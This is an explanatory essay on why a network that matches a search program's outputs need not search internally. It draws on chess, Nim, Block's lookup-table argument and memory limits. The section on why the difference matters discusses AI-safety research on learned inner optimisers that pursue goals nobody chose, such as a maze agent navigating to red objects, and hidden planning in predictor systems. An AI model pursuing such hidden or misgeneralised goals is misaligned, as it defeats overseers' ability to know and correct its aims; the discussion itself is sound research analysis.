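# Why matching a search algorithm's outputs does not show that a network searches

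## Functions, algorithms and imitation training

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and it is hard to infer from the weights. A search program, such as a chess engine or a route planner, follows steps that a programmer chose. It lists options, works out where they lead, scores the results and picks the best.

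Researchers often train networks on the answers of search programs, mostly for speed, since a network can answer in one quick pass while the search has to examine thousands of possibilities. The trained network's answers can come close to the search program's, but this agreement does not show how the network produces them. It may have learned to search, or it may have picked up good rules of thumb, stored a great many cases or found some other exact method.

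### One function, many algorithms

A function maps inputs to outputs without specifying how the outputs are computed. An algorithm is a procedure that computes a function, including the intermediate steps and the quantities it stores.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) uses the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Given 48 and 18, it produces the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Given the same numbers, it produces 30, 12 and 6, and also returns 6. The two versions compute the same function for all pairs of positive whole numbers but use different steps.

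It is unclear whether these two versions are different algorithms. On a very simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions coincide. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also treats the matter as partly subjective. It describes one extreme in which every program is its own algorithm, and another in which all programs that compute the same function count as one algorithm. At the second extreme, a network that matched a chess engine's outputs would have the same algorithm as the engine by definition, however it produced them.

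Whether a network runs the engine's algorithm depends on the level of detail at which the two are compared. A network can search without copying the engine line by line, so it is more useful to ask the coarser question of whether the network generates alternatives and compares them at all.

### Search, heuristics and lookup in one chess position

In a chess position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on a5 and an undefended knight on b1. The best move is rook to e8. It is checkmate because Black's own pawns shut the king in and no black piece can take the rook or block the check.

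*Search* means generating candidate options or future states, evaluating them, and choosing by the result. In this position, a search program would generate White's nineteen legal moves, try Black's replies to each, and find that rook to e8 leaves Black in check with no legal reply. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the input to an answer without generating and comparing alternatives. The heuristic "If the enemy king sits behind three unmoved pawns and your rook has an open file, play the rook to the last rank" gives the right move, but "Take any undefended piece" fails because it takes the knight. A *lookup table* stores pairs of inputs and answers, and a program uses it by finding the entry that matches the input. A table that pairs this position with "rook to e8" gives the right move here, and a large enough table could in principle match any search.

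If the black rook is on a8 instead of a5, rook to e8 is a blunder because Black can take the rook. The search program finds this out by trying the move. The open-file rule still selects that move, and the table has no entry for this position unless someone stored it too. Adding a clause about defenders on the last rank would make the rule right again. Heuristics can be very good, and enough of them together can be hard to tell from a search.

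Real systems combine search with learned judgement. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, searches through future moves but scores positions with a small, fast neural network. That network was trained on the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human chess heuristics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, uses its network to guide the search as well as to evaluate positions. According to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), the network gives each move a "first glance" probability and estimates the outcome of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs as it repeatedly simulates how play might continue, and the program plays the move that the simulations visited most.

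### How imitation training works

In imitation training a search program supplies the answers and a network learns to predict them. The chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows each step. They downloaded 10 million games from the website Lichess and extracted the board positions, about 530 million of them. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the percentage chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels, or roughly 8,864 days of engine time if run one after another. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins. The network reads a position *s* and a move *a*, and outputs a probability for each bin *z*. Training then lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the prediction is from the label:

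loss = − Σ_z q(z) log P(z | s, a)

Here P is the network's prediction and q is the label. The label is a smooth distribution centred on Stockfish's estimate, with its weight spread over the estimate's bin and the bins around it.

Stockfish may have examined a huge number of positions to arrive at "62%", but only the 62% enters the loss formula. The formula doesn't include the lines of play the engine explored or what happens inside the network, so two networks with identical outputs get identical losses. Training uses the network's internal computations to work out which weights to change, but it has no information about the engine's intermediate steps. Many loss functions also contain a regularisation term, which typically penalises large weights. This term can favour one network over another of equal accuracy, but not because it resembles the search.

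The imitation target, meaning whatever the network has to reproduce, varies a good deal:

- **The chosen move.** The network outputs a probability for every possible move, and the loss is −log P(a* | s), where a* is the engine's choice. This is known as behavioural cloning. The label carries no hint of how close the second-best move came.
- **Values.** The label is the engine's estimate for each move, as above, or a single estimate for the position.
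- **Visit counts.** The label records how a tree search divided its attention among the available moves.
- **Written steps.** The label is a trace, a written record of the search's intermediate steps, which the network learns to write out before its answer.

Visit counts need some explaining, because they look like a glimpse of the search itself. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) sets out for AlphaZero, the search turns its counts into a probability for each move:

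π(a | s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

N(s, a) is the number of simulations that began with move *a*, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the most-visited move dominates. With τ = 1, a move that received 300 of 400 visits gets a probability of 0.75. The network learns to predict these probabilities and, separately, the final result of the game. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of similar systems, describes a variant in which the network learns the search's value estimate instead. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which supply new labels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that search makes the new games slightly better than the ones already in the training data. The network can therefore improve by copying them. But the counts cover only the first move of each simulation, so the labels omit the tree of replies and counter-replies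 beneath it.

Traces are the exception, because they turn intermediate steps into outputs that the loss can compare. Even then, the loss does not measure how the network computes each written step.

The code around a network can itself perform a search. To play chess with a value-predicting network, Ruoss and colleagues run it on every legal move and pick the move with the highest predicted value. They call this play without explicit search, and it builds no tree of future positions. But the surrounding code generates options, evaluates them and chooses by the result, so it is a search one move deep on the definition above. The behavioural-cloning network needs no such loop. For both networks, the question that matters is what happens within a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

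### What counts as search inside a network

Discussion usually starts from a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They stress that this depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no algorithm that looks for ways to do so. They also admit that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to check whether a given network is one.

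Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a slightly different distinction, between selection and control. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each before it settles on one. A control process gets only one path through the world and has to act well along the way, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. A chess program does both, because it gets one chance at each move in the game and chooses that move by running a selection process internally. Demski acknowledges that the boundary is blurry. A clever search must decide which option to examine next, and every such decision uses time it cannot get back, so selection can also involve control.

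*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. Direct optimisation works out an answer to each problem as it arises, while amortised optimisation learns a map from problems to solutions in advance and then applies it. Imitation training is amortised by construction, but the learned map could still contain a direct optimiser if that were the best way to predict the answers. Conjecture thought this would be difficult for current designs, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no natural support for loops or branching. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the space of networks without loops is large and rich. The reader added that language models imitate goal-directed people quite well, which suggests something close to search inside the forward pass.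 The response to this was that enough training could produce heuristics with the same effect.

*Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 post, takes the most sceptical position, that the question has little content. It argues that a search of unlimited length cannot fit into a limited number of layers, so a network has to approximate it with a series of heuristics. Search and its alternatives then both become variations on "a pile of heuristics". The post lists ten substeps that a search might contain, including generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing and merging options, and tries to build a definition that covers every combination. The result is so broad that the post calls it useless and suggests looking for individual substeps instead.

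Having a limited number of layers bounds a network's computation, but it does not rule out search. A program that tries White's nineteen moves and every reply to each, then stops, does a bounded amount of computation and is still searching. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network designed to calculate its outputs using a tree search over internal representations of future states. So a network's computation can include a search, at least when someone builds it in, but this example does not show whether training would produce one unaided.

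The line between search and heuristics is still blurred. A network might weigh two candidate moves, look one reply ahead for one of them, and settle everything else by pattern recognition. Calling this "search" or "heuristics" gives a reader very little information. It is more informative to ask whether the network represents alternatives, whether some internal quantity scores them, and whether the output depends on those scores. Look-ahead is a weaker property than search. It is the internal use of information about future moves or states to choose the present output. A network can have look-ahead without comparing alternatives, for instance if it recognises a familiar combination and recalls how it ends.

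### Why the difference matters

A system that searches works out the consequences of actions in the current case, so it can find an action that no training example contained. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect searching systems to cope better with novel situations. Search also keeps the goal somewhat separate from the means. If the scoring rule in a chess engine is reversed, the same procedure will search for ways to lose as competently as it searched for ways to win, whereas a collection of chess heuristics has no single part to reverse.

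Unintended search worries people because the same search procedure can serve different goals, including ones nobody chose. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Later the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent may go to the doors, or it may navigate expertly to the red objects, because reaching something red earned the same reward throughout training. The separation between search and goal also appeals to safety researchers, because if they could find the search inside a network, they might be able to read off its goal or even replace it.

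The contrast has limits. Researchers trained a video-game agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. It may have planned its route there or just learned the habit of going there, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. *Selection vs Control* makes the general point that a control process could also go badly wrong, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. Conversely, a network that searches over chess moves to predict an engine's answer need not have any goals in the wider world.

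Still, some safety proposals depend on what kind of algorithm training produces. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and assigns probabilities to answers but has no goals of its own. It answers questions with a neural network that learns to approximate a calculation that would take too much computation to do exactly. The proposal classes the system as not goal-directed largely because of its training objective, but an objective that scores only answers leaves the internal procedure open, as it does with chess. The paper acknowledges this gap and gives further reasons to think hidden planning unlikely: the system keeps no memory between questions, the training objective does not reward effects on the world, and the network has no unused capacity, so using computation for secret plans would make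 its predictions worse. However, planning that improved the predictions would make up for the computation it used, and if it went unnoticed, it would weaken the case that the system is not goal-directed.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond to the objection more formally. They argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors across many questions, whether or not an inner optimiser caused them. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training begins, at any given level of training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The bound is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting internal search. But it does require C × R to be small, and an internal planner is one of the few things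 that could coordinate many errors, since a single mechanism would generate them all. Bengio and colleagues name an inner optimiser hidden in the weights as the remaining concern.

### Three ways to look inside

If outputs cannot show whether a network searches, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They mostly use three methods.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. One might record a chess network's activations on thousands of positions and train a probe to predict where a piece will stand two moves later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself.

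*Ablation* means disabling part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measuring what changes. If the network stops finding checkmates, the part contributed to finding them. But disabling the part may also put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a large effect can be misleading.

*Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from another input and measures the effect on the output. In the position above, one could run the network with the black rook on a5 and again with it on a8, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the network no longer chooses rook to e8, those activations carry information that decides the move. However, a heuristic that checks for defenders on the last rank could produce the same result as a search that found the recapture.

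## Why equal outputs leave the algorithm open

A machine prints 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone enters the numbers 1 to 5. It may just repeat each number, or it may compute (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, because the product is zero for each of those five numbers. Entering 6 distinguishes the two programs, since the first prints 6 and the second prints 126. But a machine that prints 126 could finish the calculation by adding n, or by adding 2n and then subtracting n. These two programs give the same answer for every number, so no input can distinguish them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan devised the formula, and Buller uses it in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* to ask how anyone could find out which program a machine runs.

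The example contains two gaps. The *function gap* is that many functions can fit a limited set of inputs and outputs but differ on other inputs. The *algorithm gap* is that many algorithms compute the same function. Testing more inputs can narrow the function gap but not the algorithm gap. Both gaps apply to a network that imitates a chess engine. It matches the engine on some share of the positions that researchers test, which doesn't show what it does on other positions. Even a perfect match on every legal position would not show how it finds its moves.

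### Four programs that play Nim

The game of Nim is small enough to show both gaps in full. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of three heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If each heap holds 0 to 7 counters, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions.

Each program below reads a position and returns a move. Some positions have several winning moves and some have none, so the programs follow a convention. If several moves win, the correct answer is the one in the leftmost heap. If no move wins, the correct answer is to take one counter from the leftmost nonempty heap.

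Exhaustive minimax is a search that labels each position "won" or "lost" for the player to move. The empty position is lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. Any other position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position, and lost if none does. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, there are 12 legal moves, and 120 positions can arise, counting the start. The program works through these positions and finds that 11 of the moves give the opponent a won position. The other move reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which gives the opponent the lost position 1, 4 and 5.

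The table has 512 entries. Someone could fill it in by running minimax once on every position and storing the results. The program then looks up the entry for 3, 4 and 5 and returns "reduce 3 to 1".

**The exclusive-or rule** starts by writing the heaps in binary. Under each column it puts a 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 otherwise:

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
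| 5 | 101 |
| Exclusive-or | 010 = 2 |

If the result is 0, the position is lost. Otherwise, the program takes the leftmost 1 in the result and finds a heap with a 1 in the same column. Here only the 3 has one. The program then flips that heap's digits wherever the result has a 1, which turns 011 into 001. So the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. The program gets exact answers without examining the opponent's possible replies.

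The heuristic is "Cut the largest heap down to the size of the second largest", with the usual convention if those two are equal. Suppose every training example came from one of the 169 positions with at least one empty heap. The heuristic gives the correct answer in all of them. But with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it cuts the 5 to 4. The opponent then removes the heap of 3, copies each move made in one remaining heap in the other, and takes the last counter. The heuristic turns a win into a loss in this way in all 168 winnable positions that have three non-empty heaps of different sizes.

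The heuristic is one of many functions that fit those 169 examples. Even if the programs only had to answer "won" or "lost", the 343 untested positions would leave 2^343 such functions, or about 10^103.

Larger heaps split the programs in a different way:

| Heaps | Minimax | Exclusive-or rule | Table | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 4 (loses) |
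| 0, 9, 12 | 12 to 9 | 12 to 9 | no entry | 12 to 9 |
| 3, 4, 9 | 9 to 7 | 9 to 7 | no entry | 9 to 4 (loses) |

The table is perfect on the original 512 positions but useless beyond them. The heuristic fails on many of the 512 but handles heaps of any size as long as one heap is empty. A table's response to a missing entry depends on how it was built. A reader's comment on the blog post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* mentions a table that wraps around when the input is too large. Given heaps of 3, 4 and 9, a Nim table that wrapped at 8 would treat the 9 as a 1, look up 3, 4 and 1, and reduce the 4 to 2, which loses.

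Minimax and the exclusive-or rule agree however large the heaps are. The empty position has an exclusive-or of 0, and minimax labels it lost. A move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one column, and every move from a position with an exclusive-or of 0 makes it nonzero. From any nonzero position, the rule always has a move that brings the exclusive-or back to 0. Minimax therefore labels a position lost exactly when its exclusive-or is 0.

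The two programs need to break ties between winning moves in the same way. With heaps of 5, 6 and 7, a player can win by reducing the 5 to 1, the 6 to 2 or the 7 to 3, and 112 of the 512 positions have three winning moves. If the programs chose different moves in these positions only because they checked the heaps in a different order, an observer might mistake this for a deeper difference.

Whether two different programs ever give different outputs also depends on what inputs are possible. A network that reads exactly three binary digits per heap cannot receive a heap of 9, so the table, the rule and minimax agree on every input it can receive.

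### What agreement does to the odds

Bayes' rule puts the point about evidence exactly. Let D be the answers a network gave, and let A and B be two proposals about the algorithm it runs. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the answers. The last term is the prior odds, or how much more probable A was than B before anyone saw the answers. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answers are under each proposal. If they are equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

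Suppose someone initially thinks a Nim network is three times as likely to use the exclusive-or rule as minimax. The network then answers all 512 positions correctly. Both algorithms would give these answers, so the odds are still three to one, and correct answers on a million larger positions would not change them.

Suppose the network departs from its algorithm on 1% of positions and is then equally likely to make any of the other legal moves. If it runs minimax, the chance that it reduces 3 to 1 in the position 3, 4, 5 is 0.99. If it runs the heuristic, which picks a different move, the chance is 0.01/11, or about 0.0009. Seeing the network reduce 3 to 1 therefore multiplies the odds of minimax over the heuristic by 1,089, whereas its answers on the 169 positions with an empty heap don't change those odds at all. Correct answers can thus be strong evidence against a crude heuristic without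 being any evidence for search over another exact method.

Buller likewise counts an observation as relevant evidence only if it gives some reason to prefer one of the competing theories to another. He says he has no argument for this assumption, but the formula provides one for a choice between two theories. When the outputs don't favor either theory, the choice depends on the prior odds, which must be based on something else, such as which solutions training tends to reach.

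### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an enormous lookup table to argue that a system's outputs do not determine whether it is intelligent. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. That definition was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

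People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team that lists every one in which at least one side talks sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would satisfy a definition of intelligence based only on behaviour, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

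The argument is easier to make about search than about intelligence. Someone could insist that Block's machine is intelligent, since people disagree about what "intelligent" means. But search is by definition a kind of procedure, so a lookup table for Nim doesn't search.

Block also gives a chess example, which he had heard really happened. A man plays two grandmasters at once, playing Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's move onto the other board. His moves are as good as theirs, though he doesn't need to know how to choose a move.

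Nobody could build the conversation machine, which by Block's rough figures would need 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies to this objection that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is a good reply about a definition, but which algorithm a trained network runs is an empirical question, and the size of the table is strong evidence that the network isn't using one. His machine shows that the outputs do not logically imply the process, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network is a table.

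The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on the internal processing. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. A trimmed version of his machine might pass if a system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, but people might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

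Another objection is that the table covers only an hour, so a test of unpredictable length would expose it. Block points out that people can't converse forever either. Saying that a person could go on indefinitely with unlimited memory and no boredom or death is already a claim about mechanisms inside the person. In Nim, the equivalent of a longer test is a larger heap, which can expose the table but can't distinguish minimax from the exclusive-or rule.

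*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the machine is a weaker example than Block supposed of different processes producing the same behaviour. The two exact Nim programs would still be an example, since their moves match in every position.

### Producing the same outputs and carrying out the same process

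Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a network on a chess engine, because they wanted to know how people solve problems and most of their evidence was what people said and did. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, Zenon Pylyshyn distinguishes two standards for a computer model of the mind. A model is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also uses the same algorithm.

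Buller calls two weakly equivalent programs strongly equivalent if every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the steps between states correspond too. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the exclusive-or rule first combines 3 and 4 to get 7, then combines 7 and 5 to get 2. Minimax labels 120 positions as won or lost. These steps can't be paired up, so the programs are only weakly equivalent.

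Some psychologists concluded that weak equivalence was the most their field could achieve without looking at the brain. Pylyshyn disagreed, arguing that every science has only observations to go on, and nobody thinks this makes the shape of the Earth unknowable. He also pointed out that some behaviour is evidence about the process, such as what people say when they think aloud as they work and how long they take.

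Timing helps distinguish algorithms because they slow down on different inputs. The Nim positions 0, 0, 15 and 5, 5, 5 both contain 15 counters. Minimax has to label 16 positions for the first and 216 for the second, even if it labels each one only once. The exclusive-or rule does about the same work for both. Pylyshyn calls two programs *complexity equivalent* if their use of time or other resources varies with the input in the same way. He treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

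In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg used timing to study a simple search. People memorised a list of one to six digits. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. This suggests that they checked the whole list even after finding a match. A search that stopped at the match would give the same answers faster, so Buller warns against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure. However, the timings do not rule out several comparisons made at the same time, which would also take longer for longer lists if they competed for a limited resource.

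Buller also argues that timing can be evidence for one program over another only if the program's states correspond to definite kinds of brain state. He concludes that researchers have to study the mind's procedures and the brain together.

Response time is much less useful for telling whether a neural network searches. A forward pass runs through the same layers for every input, so an easy position takes as long as a hard one whatever the network computes. Training the network to predict how long the original search took would not help either. Pylyshyn points out that a model of a person that prints a reaction time with its answer has not explained the reaction time, however accurate the predicted time is. The same applies to a network that predicts a chess engine's visit counts.

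### Where one algorithm becomes another

Strong equivalence requires deciding which steps to compare, and Blass and colleagues argue that no single choice suits every purpose. In one of their examples, a program feeds one calculation's output into another. It can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever it needs one, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with a small device would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory might consider the difference a detail.

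They also show that a series of small changes can turn one algorithm into another. Someone sorting a pile of exam papers can divide it into stacks, sort each stack by inserting the papers one at a time, and then merge the stacks. This is mergesort if every stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, yet enough of these changes lead from insertion sort to mergesort.

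In Nim, a similar chain of programs runs from search to lookup. A program could store the answer for every position with at most k counters in total and search until it reaches one of those. With k = 0 it is ordinary minimax. With k = 21 it stores all 512 positions and never searches. With k = 20 it searches only from the position 7, 7, 7, and looks just one move ahead. The two ends of the chain are plainly different, but no value of k marks the point where searching stops and lookup begins. A trained network could fall anywhere along such a chain.

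A precise definition of "algorithm" can remove the vagueness, but it requires choosing what counts as the same algorithm. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the records of a program's steps. Under this definition, two differently written programs that leave a true-or-false value unchanged count as the same algorithm. For Nim, the verdict would depend on how much detail the traces recorded.

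### When the difference matters

People disagree about whether it matters how two programs work if they give the same output for every input. Flanagan accepted both ways of finishing his formula as explanations of the machine. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the states the machine passes through. A reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gave a more practical reason not to care, which is that for most purposes, computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its lookup table. The post's author agreed that the difference matters little if the outputs match on every conceivable input, but argued that such cases are rare because most interesting systems face far more possible inputs than they could store.

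A person who wants answers from a fixed program can ignore its algorithm if they know the answers will always be correct and don't mind how much computation they take. Otherwise, the algorithm can matter a good deal.

A network's regular behaviour on its training distribution, the population of inputs from which its examples came, may reflect those inputs more than the way the network works. It may therefore not persist when the inputs change, as they often do. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes a box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer sequence. The box is sending English text in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", not from the wiring. If the same box sent German, the pattern would disappear. Similarly, the Nim heuristic plays well when the third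 heap is empty but can fail once that heap is filled.

Two algorithms that compute the same function can give different outputs when computing time is limited. With three heaps of 1,000 counters, minimax has to label about a billion positions, while the exclusive-or rule only has to combine three ten-digit binary numbers. Given enough time, the two programs always agree, but on a computer that stops every program after a million steps, only the rule will produce an answer.

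Changing the goal affects each algorithm differently. In another version of Nim, whoever takes the last counter loses. To adapt minimax, a programmer changes the label of the empty position from "lost" to "won", and the same search then finds the right moves. The exclusive-or rule needs a new clause for the endgame, which someone has to discover. With heaps of 0, 1 and 5, for example, the old rule reduces the 5 to 1, but the right move is now to take all five. The table needs new entries. The winner changes in only eight of the 512 positions, those where no heap holds more than one counter, but nothing in the table shows which positions these are.

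Networks that agree on every input can also give different outputs after the same further training. For example, suppose one network multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2, and another multiplies it by two weights in turn, a = 1 and b = 2, so both double every number. Each is then trained for one step on an example in which the input 1 should give 3, with a squared-error loss of ½(output − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. This raises w to 2.1 in the first network, and a to 1.2 and b to 2.1 in the second. Given the input 1, the first network now outputs 2.1 and the second outputs 1.2 × 2.1 = 2.52.

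## What limits on memory and computation rule out

A lookup table and a search can give the same outputs, but they need different amounts of memory and time, and a trained network has fixed limits on both. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million weights, which limit how many answers it can store, and 16 layers, which limit how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If an algorithm needs more memory or more sequential steps than the network has, the network cannot be running it, however well the outputs match.

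### Tables too big to build

Even for simple addition, a table of answers can be too large for any possible memory. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add but must total lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person uses a book with a chapter for every possible first number, a section for every possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with the total at the end. The book needs 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

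A partial book would hardly help. With 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could store when Levesque wrote, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180. Stuart Shieber made a related argument in 2007 about Block's conversation machine. He estimated how many bits anyone could physically store, and according to Levesque, all of those estimates fall well short of what the book requires.

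A short pamphlet could replace the book. It needs only the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, and that anyone who can get all 10^200 totals right must be adding in some way. He uses "adding" broadly enough to include someone who works in ten-digit blocks instead of digits, looking up the sum of two whole numbers in a table of 10^20 entries and repeating this down the list. Ruling out the complete table is enough to show that a person adds in this broad sense, but not that a program searches, since a Nim program too small to contain the table could be running minimax, the exclusive-or rule or a heuristic.

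A table can also shrink if it stores its entries in a compact code. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how far this can go. Suppose a table has M entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the i-th distinct entry occurs m_i times. The best code gives common entries short codewords, and the table then takes up at least

Σ_i m_i log₂(M / m_i) bits.

If a program passes 1,000 tests in which no input or output occurs twice, M is 2,000. Each entry needs about 11 bits, so the table needs about 22,000 bits, and a 10,000-bit program that passes these tests is not a table. More tests would raise the bound without lengthening the program. But the function gap remains, and the program may use a small table for part of the computation. For example, a program that squares the last digit of any whole number can extract the digit and look up its square among ten stored answers.

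### The chess network's memory

To apply this argument to a network, we need to know how much its weights can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training networks on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added strings, the stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style networks.

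At that rate, 270 million weights can store about 970 million bits. The chess training data contains about 530 million boards, with roughly 30 legal moves each. Recording one of 30 equally likely moves takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, so storing the best move for every board would take about 2.6 billion bits, or 2.7 times what the network can hold. A full lookup table would need even more space, because it would also have to store the boards.

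Lower estimates of capacity widen the gap. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, reports about 2 bits per weight for facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, which would give the chess network 540 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the estimates as 2 to 4 bits per weight, and even 4 would give only 1.1 billion bits. The chess network probably stored much less than it could have, because it went through its training data fewer than three times. Storing all 15.3 billion of the engine's estimates instead of just the best moves would take up to 107 billion bits, at a maximum of 7 bits each. That is about 110 times the network's capacity at 3.6 bits per weight.

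These figures are rough, because the networks whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have at most 7 million weights, and the chess calculation extrapolates their result about fortyfold. A bigger problem is that best moves are far from random. Often only a few moves are worth considering, for instance when a player has to recapture a piece, and this makes the list easier to compress. The network has room for about 1.8 bits per board, enough to choose among three or four equally likely moves. If simple rules could narrow every board to that many candidates, the weights could hold the final choice for all 530 million boards. Alternatively, the network could store the best move for 37% of the boards and use heuristics for the rest. The calculation rules out a full, uncompressed table, but not heuristics or mixtures like these, and it gives no reason to prefer search to either.

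A network with enough capacity to store a table of answers won't necessarily store one. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 weights to memorise half of the division problems for the prime 113. Yet some networks with more than enough capacity mastered unseen problems as soon as they mastered the training examples. Only still larger networks, which memorise faster, consistently memorised the training examples first.

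### How many steps fit in one forward pass

The chess network is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, here mostly the characters that describe the board, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates all the tokens' numbers at once, using information from other tokens, but the layers run one after another. A forward pass can therefore include a huge amount of arithmetic but only a short chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

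A chess engine examines thousands of positions, largely in sequence, so a 16-layer network cannot copy its search one step at a time. But many of a search's steps may be able to run in parallel. In Nim, minimax labels 120 positions when it starts from heaps of 3, 4 and 5. Every move removes counters, so a position's label depends only on positions with fewer counters, and a parallel machine can label all positions with the same number of counters at once. That number ranges from 0 to 12, so the machine needs 13 rounds instead of 120 steps. A network could save steps in the same way by processing many positions in each layer.

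Computer scientists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits, which are built from gates that each output 0 or 1. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, or check whether most of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input length n grows. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each of its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

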